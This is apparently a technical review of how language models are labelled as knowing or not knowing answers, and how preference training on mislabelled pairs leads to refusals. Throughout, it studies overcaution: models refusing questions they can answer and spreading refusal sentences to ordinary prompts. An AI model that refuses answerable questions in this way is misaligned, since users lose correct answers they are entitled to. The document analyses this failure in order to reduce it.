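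A grader can agree with human judgement on nearly all answers and still miss most of the correct ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested exact match, which accepts a reply only if it equals the reference answer. The questions were about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and 1,080 answers were checked by hand. Exact match was right on at least 98 percent of answers for each kind of question, but it recognised only 19 to 40 percent of the correct answers. Accuracy was high because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored almost as well.

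The totals in that result are much smaller than the number of answers drawn, so the researchers seem to have counted each distinct wording once. A rare paraphrase would then count as much as the model's usual reply, and exact match probably missed a smaller share of the sampled answers than reported. Cheng and colleagues' string match is also more lenient than exact match, since it allows other words around the reference answer.

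A smaller check suggests a milder problem. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, reviewed 100 answers that exact match had rejected. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the reference answer and four differed from it only in specificity. With a sample this small, the true share of acceptable answers among those rejected could be from about 5 to 18 percent. The effect on labels depends on how the acceptable answers are spread across questions. If one rejected answer in ten were acceptable and these were scattered at random, 65 percent of questions with ten rejected answers would have at least one acceptable answer among them. If they were concentrated in as few questions as possible, the share would be 10 percent.

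*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* shows how much the choice of grader alone can change the labels. The researchers graded the same sampled answers with exact match, ROUGE (a measure of word overlap) and a judge model, Gemma-3 12B. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each grader rejected all five answers.

| Dataset | Exact match | ROUGE | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 66.8 | 49.8 | 47.7 |
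| MedQA | 88.0 | 80.3 | 67.3 |
| SciQ | 40.0 | 25.8 | 14.4 |

Under the paper's rule, a question with no accepted answer counts as unknown. On SciQ, the judge accepted an answer for at least 64 percent of the questions that exact match would label unknown. The corresponding shares are 28 percent on HaluEval and 23 percent on MedQA. These measured relabelling rates are all far above the few percent expected from bad luck in the HaluEval calculation.

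These results depend on the judge's accuracy. One human annotator marked 500 answers to 100 questions from HaluEval and MedQA, and the judge agreed with the annotator on 93 to 94 percent of them. ROUGE agreed on 82 to 84 percent, although the researchers had picked its cut-off to match this annotator as closely as possible. Exact match agreed on 63 percent for HaluEval and 71 percent for MedQA. When one accepted answer is enough to label a question "known", a lenient judge can mislabel many unknown questions. If it accepted one wrong answer in twenty, 23 percent of the questions with five wrong answers would be labelled "known". Some of the relabelled questions may therefore have been unknown.

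It is also hard to check how often judge models reject correct answers. In *Inside-Out*, the researchers read 540 answers that the judge (Qwen2.5 14B) had rejected and found no correct ones. That result is compatible with up to about 0.5 percent of rejected answers being correct. The judge rejected more than 311,000 answers to the questions about spouses alone, so at that rate it would have missed some 1,700 correct answers to those questions, compared with about 3,400 that it found.

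### Labels that depend on the prompt

If a researcher draws every answer with the same prompt, the sampled accuracy converges to the model's accuracy with that prompt, which may be unusually low. Suppose a model averages 0.6 on a question across the prompts that users might write, but only 0.3 with the one in the labelling script. At τ = 0.5, the question then has an 85 percent chance of being labelled "unknown" after ten draws, compared with 17 percent at an accuracy of 0.6.

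The 2024 paper by Gekhman and colleagues measured how common this dependence is. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, and a large set of questions made from facts in Wikidata, an open database. As the model had no training in following instructions, each prompt showed it four example questions with answers before the real one. For every question the researchers wrote ten prompts with different examples. They took one answer at temperature 0 and sixteen at temperature 0.5 from each, 170 answers in all, and sorted the questions into four grades:

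- **HighlyKnown:** the temperature-0 answer is correct with all ten prompts.
- **MaybeKnown:** the temperature-0 answer is correct with some prompts and wrong with others.
- **WeaklyKnown:** the temperature-0 answer is always wrong, but at least one of the 160 sampled answers is correct.
- **Unknown:** all 170 answers are wrong.

Of their 81,700 training questions, 24 percent were HighlyKnown, 25 percent MaybeKnown, 17 percent WeaklyKnown and 34 percent Unknown. For the MaybeKnown questions, a label based on one temperature-0 answer would depend on which four examples came before the question. One of these questions asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize. The model correctly named Punta Gorda after some sets of examples but named Belmopan, the national capital, after others.

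*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same grades with twenty prompts per fact. It puts 46.6 percent of facts in HighlyKnown, 32.4 percent in MaybeKnown and 5.3 percent in WeaklyKnown. The MaybeKnown share suggests that newer models' answers still depend on the prompt. The share is larger here, but that doesn't show that they depend on it more, since every extra prompt gives the model another chance to answer inconsistently.

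WeaklyKnown questions are weaker evidence of mislabelling. A question gets this grade if as few as one of 160 sampled answers is correct, and some questions can be answered by a lucky guess. In the paper's example, which asks for Scott McGrew's occupation, the model guessed "film director", "actor" and "musician" as well as the correct "journalist". After fine-tuning on various mixtures of questions, the model answered between 7 and 17 percent of the WeaklyKnown test questions correctly, compared with between 37 and 70 percent of the MaybeKnown ones. Refusing a WeaklyKnown question would be reasonable under most penalties for error, while refusing a MaybeKnown one often would not be.

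A researcher can address this source of error by changing the prompt for each draw. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* uses three newly chosen examples for each of its five answers. The binomial formula still holds, with *p* as the average accuracy over prompts, and more draws bring the count closer to the right value. Both designs vary the examples but not the question, so neither measures what happens when a user phrases the question differently.

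### Knowledge that sampling does not bring out

The sampling temperature can also lower the count. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1 from each of three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On average, 13.3 percent of the samples were correct, while the temperature-0 answer was correct 21.2 percent of the time. For Gemma, the figures were 11.3 and 22.7 percent. If developers label questions at temperature 1 and then run the model at temperature 0, the count will understate what the model can do on questions where its most likely answer is correct but it often samples other answers.

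Cheng and colleagues sampled each token (a word or piece of a word) only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90 percent of the probability. This makes stray errors rarer, so the sampled answers should be closer to the temperature-0 answer. It also excludes any correct answer that begins with a token outside this group, however many samples the researcher draws.

*Inside-Out* looks for an extreme case, in which a model can recognise the right answer but practically never gives it. The researchers used about 1,700 questions, each with a single correct answer that is hard to guess. They added the reference answer to each question's sampled answers if the model hadn't produced it. They then scored every candidate and measured how often a correct answer scored above a wrong one.

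Some scores used only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, such as the probability of the answer itself or the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The other kind came from a probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations for a question and an answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. The researchers trained one probe per model on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

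The probe ranked answers better than any of the probability scores for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its score was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best alternative, with a range from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of all questions, the model never gave a correct answer but the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. For 7.2 percent of all questions, the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent.

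One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76 percent. "Volvo" had 1.2 percent, and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", had almost zero. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Ten draws would miss "Volvo" about 89 percent of the time, and the question would then be labeled "unknown" even at τ = 0.1.

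The 9 percent amounts to about one in six of the questions that the model never answered correctly. These questions should not be added to the rate of false unknowns, because true accuracy on them is close to zero and the label describes the model's behaviour correctly. A refusal saves the user from a wrong answer, though it also gives up any correct answer that another method might have recovered. So far, that loss is modest. Letting the probe pick from the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy reached 32.0 percent only when the researchers supplied the reference answer, which no developer could do for a real user's question.

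The probe's training data also leave some doubt about its results. The right answers were temperature-0 replies that matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which produces more erratic text. The probe may have partly learned to prefer answers phrased like a reference, which could lead it to rank a reference answer first even if the model had not stored the fact.

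### Checks of the labels themselves

An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purging the Gray Zone* that labeling questions as known or unknown by whether the model answered correctly produces "significant label noise", because lucky guesses are marked correct and some right answers are marked wrong for their format. They trained a probe to predict these labels for TriviaQA questions from the model's internal activations, then divided the questions into ten groups by their distance from the probe's dividing line. For the closest group, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen known question above a randomly chosen unknown one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

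That result is consistent with noisy labels but doesn't show how many of the labels are wrong. A question that the model answers correctly half the time gets its label largely by chance, so no probe could predict that label well. A probe can also fail on accurate labels when a straight line can't separate the two groups.

The 2024 paper by Gekhman and colleagues has a more direct test. If the model could answer the questions graded Unknown, a version fine-tuned to answer similar questions should get a fair number of them right. Across five fine-tuned versions, each tested after early stopping and again after much longer training, accuracy on the Unknown test questions never exceeded 3.2 percent. Damage from training can't explain this, because the version trained on MaybeKnown questions still answered 98 percent of HighlyKnown questions correctly after early stopping, but only 1 percent of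 Unknown ones.

This is good evidence that few of those labels were wrong, but the labeling procedure was much stricter than the ones most honesty training uses. A question was labeled Unknown only if the model failed it 170 times, across ten prompts. When the researchers used fewer prompts, the fine-tuned model answered more of the "Unknown" questions correctly. They used exact match to grade answers for both the labels and the later test, so a valid answer in an unexpected wording could have counted as wrong both times.

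A full audit would start with questions labelled unknown after ten sampled answers, sample many new answers to each using varied prompts, and have people grade those answers. None of these studies combined all three steps. With 300 questions and 100 new answers to each, a developer could estimate the share of wrong labels to within about three percentage points if that share was near 8.5 percent. This would take 30,000 answers, far fewer than the more than 15 million that Gekhman and colleagues generated to grade their questions.

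## What a wrong label does in direct preference optimization

When a question the model can answer is labeled "unknown", DPO trains on a pair that ranks a refusal above another reply. If the wrong label came from unlucky sampling, the other reply is usually a real mistake, so the refusal is rightly preferred. The harm is that no pair ranks the correct answer above the refusal. If the wrong label came from a grading error, the rejected reply may be the correct answer, in which case the pair trains the model to prefer refusing over answering correctly.

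### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for one pair as

loss = −log σ(*M*), where

*M* = β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)].

- *x* is the question, *y*⁺ the chosen reply and *y*⁻ the rejected reply.
- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives reply *y* to question *x*.
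- π₀(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the reference model, which stays fixed.
- β is a positive number that controls how far the model may move from the reference. With a smaller β, probabilities have to change more to reduce the loss by the same amount.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*M*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*M*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Before training, the two models are identical, so *M* is 0 and σ(*M*) is 0.5. We can read σ(*M*) as how well the model satisfies the pair. It gets close to 1 only when the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one has risen greatly since training began, and it never reaches 1, so no pair is ever fully satisfied.

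Training changes the model's parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss, which is

−β × (1 − σ(*M*)) × [∇ log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) − ∇ log π(*y*⁻ | *x*)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Each step therefore favours the chosen reply over the rejected one. The weight 1 − σ(*M*) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model satisfies the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

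Both formulas contain only two replies. If the correct answer is a third, the loss places no value on keeping it likely.

### Refusal over a wrong answer

Suppose the reference model gives one of three replies to a question: a correct answer with probability 0.60, a wrong answer with probability 0.35, or a refusal with probability 0.05. A label based on ten sampled replies could easily be "unknown", and under the all-correct rule it nearly always would be.

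The resulting pair ranks the refusal above the wrong answer. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' training goal, which ranks a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last. The pair does not include a correct answer.

The simplest model to train on this pair is a lookup table that stores a separate score for every reply to every question. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total for that question. A DPO step raises the refusal's score and lowers the wrong answer's score by the same amount, and doesn't change the correct answer's score. Before normalising, this multiplies the refusal's probability by some factor and divides the wrong answer's by the same factor.

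At a factor of 10, the three numbers become 0.60, 0.035 and 0.50. Dividing by their sum, 1.135, gives 0.53, 0.03 and 0.44. The table shows the results for other factors when β = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used.

| Factor | Correct | Wrong | Refusal | Pair satisfied, σ(*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 62% |
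| 20 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.11 | under 0.01 | 0.89 | 72% |

The correct answer began 12 times as likely as the refusal, so the two become equally likely at a factor of 12. By then the wrong answer has almost disappeared, and a developer would want training on this question to stop. But the pair is only 62 percent satisfied under the loss, and the gradient weight is still three-quarters of its starting value. Reaching 90 percent would take a factor of about 59,000, which would leave the correct answer with almost no probability.

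The pair helps somewhat if its effect is moderate and the model samples its replies. When an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains (*c* = 1), the expected score on this question rises from 0.25 at the start to 0.50 at a factor of 10, then falls back to 0.25 by the time the factor reaches 35. At temperature 0 the pair doesn't help, because the model already answered correctly, and its reply changes to a refusal once the factor passes 12.

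These figures depend on the two scores moving by equal amounts. The loss fixes only how much the refusal gains relative to the wrong answer, which at a factor of 12 is 12 × 12 = 144 times. The same gain, with the same loss, could come about in other ways:

| Source of the 144-fold gain | Correct | Wrong | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong answer's score falls | 0.92 | under 0.01 | 0.08 |
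| Both scores move equally | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Only the refusal's score rises | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

A developer who sees the DPO loss fall on such a pair therefore can't tell whether the model has become better or worse at answering the question.

The starting probability of a refusal also matters, and 0.05 may be too low because Cheng and colleagues' reference model had already learned to refuse during its warm-up. If the warm-up had raised the refusal to 0.20 and reduced the other two in proportion, the refusal would reach equal probability at a factor of 2.5, with the pair 55 percent satisfied.

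### Refusal over a correct answer

A grader that rejects valid answers can cause two errors in the same pair. It can lower the count enough that the question is labeled "unknown", and it can then let a correct reply through as the pair's "wrong" reply. In the lookup table, training on this reversed pair divides the correct answer's probability by the factor and leaves the wrong answer's score unchanged.

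| Factor | Correct | Wrong | Refusal | Pair satisfied, σ(*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 61% |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 65% |

At a factor of only 1.7, the wrong answer overtakes the correct one as the most likely reply, and it stays the most likely until the factor reaches 7. So at temperature 0, a reversed pair can cause a hallucination before it causes a spurious refusal. At a factor of 12, the correct answer and the refusal have exactly swapped probabilities. The expected score at *c* = 1 is then −0.30, compared with +0.46 for the pair that rejects a real mistake.

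The table treats the correct answer as a single reply. A real model may word it in several ways, and a grader may reject "Beethoven" but accept "Ludwig van Beethoven". In a lookup table the accepted wording would keep its score, so the damage would be smaller than shown here.

The two kinds of bad pair need different repairs. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) distinguishes reversed preference labels from weak and ambiguous ones, and treats each pair as clean, flipped or tied. Flipping a reversed pair would repair it by putting the correct answer above the refusal. A pair that ranks a refusal above a wrong answer is already in the right order but lacks the correct answer, so flipping it would make it worse.

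Xu and colleagues' rule for building pairs supplies that answer. If some of a model's sampled answers are right and some are wrong, the pair ranks a right answer above a wrong one and leaves out the refusal. In the lookup table, such a pair would raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.60 to 0.84 at a factor of 2. Xu and colleagues used this rule to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how well it works in DPO.

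### One refusal sentence in every unknown pair

A neural network uses the same parameters to produce all of its replies to all questions, so a training step on one pair also changes replies outside that pair.

Training on a pair of replies can also change the probability of replies outside the pair, including the correct answer to the same question. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified network trained on a single pair of one-token replies, one chosen and one rejected. Each token has a vector in the model's output layer. A third token tends to gain probability if its vector is similar to the chosen token's, and to lose probability if it is similar to the rejected token's.

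The vectors for two composers' names are probably more similar to each other than to the vector for the first word of a refusal. If so, lowering the probability of the wrong composer also lowers the probability of the right one. Suppose the log probability of the correct answer in the example falls half as much as that of the wrong answer. The refusal then becomes as likely as the correct answer at a factor of about 5 instead of 12.

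Replies to other questions change as well. Cheng and colleagues' unknown pairs all have the same 18-word refusal as the chosen reply, whereas wrong answers differ from question to question. They trained on each pair only once, at a low learning rate, and one such step can't change the probabilities of replies to a question very much. If a false unknown leads to a refusal, much of the increase in the refusal's probability has therefore probably come from other pairs with the same chosen reply.

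A fairly small number of refusals can make refusing more likely in general. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of a refusal to an ordinary prompt reached about 10 percent in the early and middle stages of training. The example was a request to describe what happens when a hurricane forms. Lu and colleagues used SFT and safety refusals, but the mechanism they describe, in which an update carries over to other prompts through shared parameters, should apply to "I don't know" as well. (How far it carries depends on how similar the network finds the questions.)

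Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen facts, is close to a deliberate test of reversed pairs. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to its own answers on questions it could answer about 20 real people. At the same time, they trained it to keep answering questions about 20 other people, then tested it on a third group of 20 and on general benchmarks.

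On the third group, a combined measure of answer quality fell from 0.61 to 0. Accuracy fell from 51 percent to between 8 and 9 percent on TriviaQA, but by only about 2 points on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Yuan and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA accuracy fell because the test's short questions and answers resemble those used for unlearning. Drawing the refusals from a list of 100 phrasings did not contain the effect.

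Some of the TriviaQA accuracy lost under DPO could come from damaged answers rather than refusals, which makes the result weaker evidence of spurious refusals. Two versions of a method that only makes answers less likely, without training the model to refuse, also reduced TriviaQA accuracy to zero. Yuan and colleagues have more direct evidence from a run that used supervised training on refusals, where the model refused most of the questions it was supposed to keep answering.

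Refusals don't always spread this far. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses a different loss with "No idea" as its fixed target, and tests the model on 400 questions close in subject to the forgotten ones, each in ten wordings. The exact phrase never appeared in the 4,000 replies, but 3.4 percent were refusals in other words and 0.8 percent garbled words from a refusal. The rate varied by topic, from 0.5 percent for questions about space missions to 9 percent for questions related to the Cod Wars. This is reassuring about refusal targets in general, but less so about questions falsely labelled unknown, because the 400 test questions were also in the training set as ones to answer, and falsely labelled questions are not.

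### The balance between the two kinds of pair

Known pairs train the model away from the shared refusal, since each ranks a correct answer above it. In Cheng and colleagues' test set, 55 percent of the questions had the label "unknown". If the training pairs had the same proportions, a batch of 64 would contain about 35 pairs that rank the refusal higher and 29 that rank it lower.

A rough calculation shows how much this balance could matter. Suppose the network can't tell known questions from unknown ones, and can only multiply the odds of refusing by the same factor *F* on every question. If a share *u* of the pairs have the refusal as the chosen reply, the loss is lowest when σ(β log *F*) = *u*, which gives

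*F* = (*u*/(1 − *u*))^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, equal numbers of the two kinds of pair give *F* = 1, so the odds of refusing don't change. The odds rise about sevenfold at 55 percent unknown pairs and nearly sixtyfold at 60 percent. In the three-reply example, the probability of refusal would rise from 0.05 to 0.28 at 55 percent and to 0.75 at 60 percent. The balance matters much less when β is larger. At β = 0.5, having 60 percent unknown pairs multiplies the odds by only 2.25.

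*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, for replies to a given question, a DPO step raises a reply's likelihood when its true chance of winning a comparison is greater than the chance implied by the current model. The calculation above is related but treats all questions as if they were one.

These factors are closer to upper limits than forecasts, because real networks can partly distinguish the questions and one epoch of training may end long before the loss reaches its minimum. The balance of pairs may also differ from the balance of labels, because an unknown question yields a pair only if the warmed-up model answers it wrongly when sampled, and a model that has learned to refuse the question may not. Cheng and colleagues' DPO model in fact refused fewer questions than their fine-tuned model did.

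The calculation does help interpret studies of noisy preferences, which have mostly found DPO fairly robust. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a DPO-trained model beat PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, in 83.0 percent of comparisons on a planning task when 10 percent of the training preferences were flipped, and in 79.6 percent when 30 percent were flipped. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern on two tasks. Each additional 10 points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30 percent, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent.

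These studies measured overall quality, and many of their errors would cancel out because a random flip is as likely to favour one style of reply as another. False unknowns all favour the same refusal sentence. A strict threshold or a grader that misses valid answers produces them without producing as many errors in the other direction.

In a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown questions, flipping 10 percent of the labels in each group leaves the balance unchanged, so *F* stays at 1. Changing 10 percent of the known labels to "unknown", and none the other way, makes 55 percent of the labels "unknown" and raises *F* to about 7, even though it introduces half as many errors. General noise-tolerant losses may therefore need testing on one-sided errors before anyone relies on them here. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*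 (2026) lists several such losses.

The unlearning studies also suggest that known pairs limit refusals more than ordinary training on correct answers. Yuan and colleagues point out that training on an answer protects its probability but doesn't specifically lower the probability of a refusal. They added a loss that raises the probability of the correct answer relative to a refusal, much as a known pair does, and gave it more weight as the refusal's probability approaches the answer's. When the unlearning method was supervised training on refusals, this loss kept the quality measure for the third group of people at 0.53, while ordinary training on correct answers left it at 0. The gain was smaller on TriviaQA, where accuracy was 34 percent with the added loss and 25 percent with ordinary training.

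The training data's coverage of questions the model should still answer matters, as does the form of the loss. When Yuan and colleagues unlearned one batch of facts after another, fewer of these questions remained and performance on general questions fell. Adding unrelated instructions to bring the set up to 2,000 examples largely prevented this. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which works with models that also read images, also draws most of its training examples from retained material to avoid "a global refusal bias".

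### Falling likelihoods and the added SFT term

DPO's loss on a pair can fall even when both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Razin and colleagues call a fall in the chosen reply's likelihood "likelihood displacement". In one experiment, they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84 on average, from 0.85 to 0.01, and the replies that became more likely included "Yes".

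*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of both chosen and rejected replies also fell on test data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 percent of the chosen replies that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. If correct answers become less likely in known pairs, further training will therefore probably not reverse the drop.

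*Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces the problem partly to the logarithm in the loss, which gives the rejected reply more weight, and notes that the lost probability moves to replies outside the pair. When a question is wrongly labeled unknown, this shift might help, since the correct answer is outside the pair, but the probability could equally go to another wrong answer.

Displacement is worst when the chosen and rejected replies are similar. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but over 70 percent of their training pairs contained two refusals, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Pairs with one refusal and one answer tended to be less prone to displacement, and all of Cheng and colleagues' pairs are of this kind.

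However, Razin and colleagues also show that a chosen reply loses more probability when it is the rejected reply for other prompts. This applies to the refusal sentence, which is the rejected reply in every pair for a known question. It may be why Cheng and colleagues' model sometimes failed to produce the sentence properly after DPO alone. It can't be the full explanation, because the failure occurred at τ = 1.0 and not at τ = 0.5, where more questions are known and the refusal should be the rejected reply in more pairs.

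Cheng and colleagues added an SFT term as a remedy. At τ = 1.0, it raised the TRUTHFUL rate from 66.14 to 77.89 percent with a weight of 0.01, and larger weights did slightly worse. At τ = 0.5, it lowered the rate from 74.28 to 72.39 percent. Part of the gain at τ = 1.0 may come from refusals becoming easier to detect, because the researchers recognised a refusal by its standard wording and would have counted a garbled one as a wrong answer.

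The SFT term strengthens whichever reply the label selects as preferred, which is the correct answer in a known pair and the refusal in a false unknown. It also affects replies that DPO leaves alone in the lookup table, because directly raising one reply's probability lowers all the others in proportion to their own probabilities. In the three-reply example, the correct answer has the highest probability, so it loses the most.

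At a weight of 0.01, this effect is small. On the first step, the SFT term lowers the correct answer's score about an eighth as much as DPO raises the refusal's score. The reduction is even smaller in Cheng and colleagues' version, which averages the SFT loss over the tokens of the reply. But the SFT term does not weaken as the model learns the preference in the DPO pair, so a developer who gives it a much larger weight to keep refusals well formed would also train the model more directly to refuse every question wrongly labeled unknown.

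## What experiments show about thresholds, labels and lost answers

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, DPO lost fewer correct answers than SFT, even though the arithmetic of preference pairs suggests that DPO on false unknowns should teach a model to refuse questions it can answer. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat with each method, using the all-ten-correct rule, which labeled 45.05 percent of the TriviaQA test questions as known. The model answered 28.57 percent of the test questions correctly after SFT and 39.30 percent after DPO, but correct refusals were 46.19 percent after SFT and only 38.59 percent after DPO.

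The table gives their results as percentages of all test questions. A refusal is correct if the question has the label "unknown".

| Method | TriviaQA: correct answers | TriviaQA: correct refusals | TriviaQA: TRUTHFUL rate | Natural Questions: correct answers | Natural Questions: correct refusals | Natural Questions: TRUTHFUL rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
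| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| Best of ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 |
| SFT on all thresholds | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 15.40 | 56.90 | 72.30 |

"Best of ten" samples ten replies from a fine-tuned model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The last row shows a single model fine-tuned on the labels from every threshold, with an instruction in each prompt that sets how cautious it should be.

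All three methods that use preference pairs gave more correct answers than SFT, so these results don't support the claim that preference training is the main cause of spurious refusals. The DPO model began as an SFT model that had already learned to refuse, and DPO seems to have made it refuse less.

Both models still answered far fewer questions correctly than an untrained one would. Yang and colleagues measured the untrained Llama-2-7b-chat at 69.07 percent correct on TriviaQA, about 30 points above the DPO model. The two studies used different graders and prompts, so the gap is approximate. Much of it is the intended effect of a threshold of 1.0.

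The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function. The SFT model was trained on all the labelled questions for up to ten epochs. The DPO model was trained with SFT on half of them, then with DPO for one epoch at a learning rate 200 times lower. Cheng and colleagues don't list scores for this model after SFT but before DPO, and those scores would show how many answers DPO recovered.

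The point at which fine-tuning stops also affects how often a model refuses known questions. The 70B checkpoint with the lowest validation loss refused many of them, so the researchers used the last checkpoint instead. The known questions it refused made up 10.78 percent of the test set, compared with 17.45 percent for the 13B model and 19.24 percent for the 7B model. These percentages understate the improvement because bigger models have more known questions to refuse.

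On Natural Questions, SFT has a higher TRUTHFUL rate than DPO, at 69.92 percent against 66.51. But the models behaved similarly on both datasets. For every 100 questions labeled "known", DPO gave 24 more correct answers than SFT on TriviaQA and 20 more on Natural Questions. For every 100 labeled "unknown", it gave 14 fewer correct refusals on TriviaQA and 11 fewer on Natural Questions. At those rates, DPO has the higher TRUTHFUL rate whenever more than about 36 percent of the questions are labeled "known", but only 24.65 percent are on Natural Questions. The reversal therefore reflects the mix of questions and the strict test labels more than any change in the models.

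### The same comparison on questions about images

*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, from April 2026, repeats the experiment with LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and set τ at 0.7. They trained on 20,000 questions and tested on 3,000, of which 60 percent were known. They tested each model with the question alone, then added an invitation to say "I don't know" and two worked examples, one of them a refusal. The results for the 7B model follow, again as percentages of all test questions.

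| Method | Question alone: correct answers | Question alone: correct refusals | With invitation: correct answers | With invitation: correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.8 | 1.8 | 45.5 | 12.4 |
| SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 36.8 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 40.0 | 26.5 |

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model.

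SFT again lost correct answers, while DPO again kept them. But given the question alone, the DPO model refused only 14 percent of the unknown questions, compared with 82 percent for the SFT model it started from, so DPO had undone most of the refusal training. SFT therefore had the higher TRUTHFUL rate in this setting, at 67.1 percent against 57.4 for DPO. With the invitation, SFT was only slightly ahead for the 7B model (64.4 percent against 63.1), and DPO was ahead for the 13B model (71.1 percent against 67.3).

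The DPO-trained model may have refused so little because 60 percent of the questions in its training pairs were known. But DPO also reduced refusals in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where only 45 percent were known, and neither study tested whether the balance of pairs was the cause.

Preference training didn't stop the refusal from spreading to known questions. The average per-token probability of the refusal sentence rose from about 45 percent before ORPO to about 53 percent after it on unknown questions, and from about 41 to 47 percent on known ones.

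They also tested the models on medical images, where they counted every refusal as truthful because the base model lacks medical expertise. That test can't detect spurious refusals, since a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. On science questions with separate known and unknown labels, SFT lowered the share of correct answers from 30.3 to 24.0 percent, while DPO raised it to 33.9 percent.

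Research on safety refusals found a similar result. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. Adding DPO after SFT lowered the false refusal rate to 11 percent, close to the untrained model's, and the models still refused every harmful request. However, the wording of the refusals got worse, and 94 to 95 percent of them were rated low quality.

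### Stricter thresholds

Both original studies varied the threshold τ and found that a higher τ produces more refusals of every kind. As Cheng and colleagues raised τ from 0.1 to 1.0, the fine-tuned model gave fewer correct answers and more correct refusals, and its TRUTHFUL rate went up. They conclude that a high threshold helps a model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

The rising TRUTHFUL rate is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the test labels probably changed with the training threshold. If they did, even a model that refused every question would have shown a rising rate over the same thresholds.

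Yang and colleagues varied the training threshold τ but avoided this problem, because their scores depend on the original model's temperature-0 answers regardless of τ. Raising τ increased both prudence and over-conservativeness.

### Ten examples for each question

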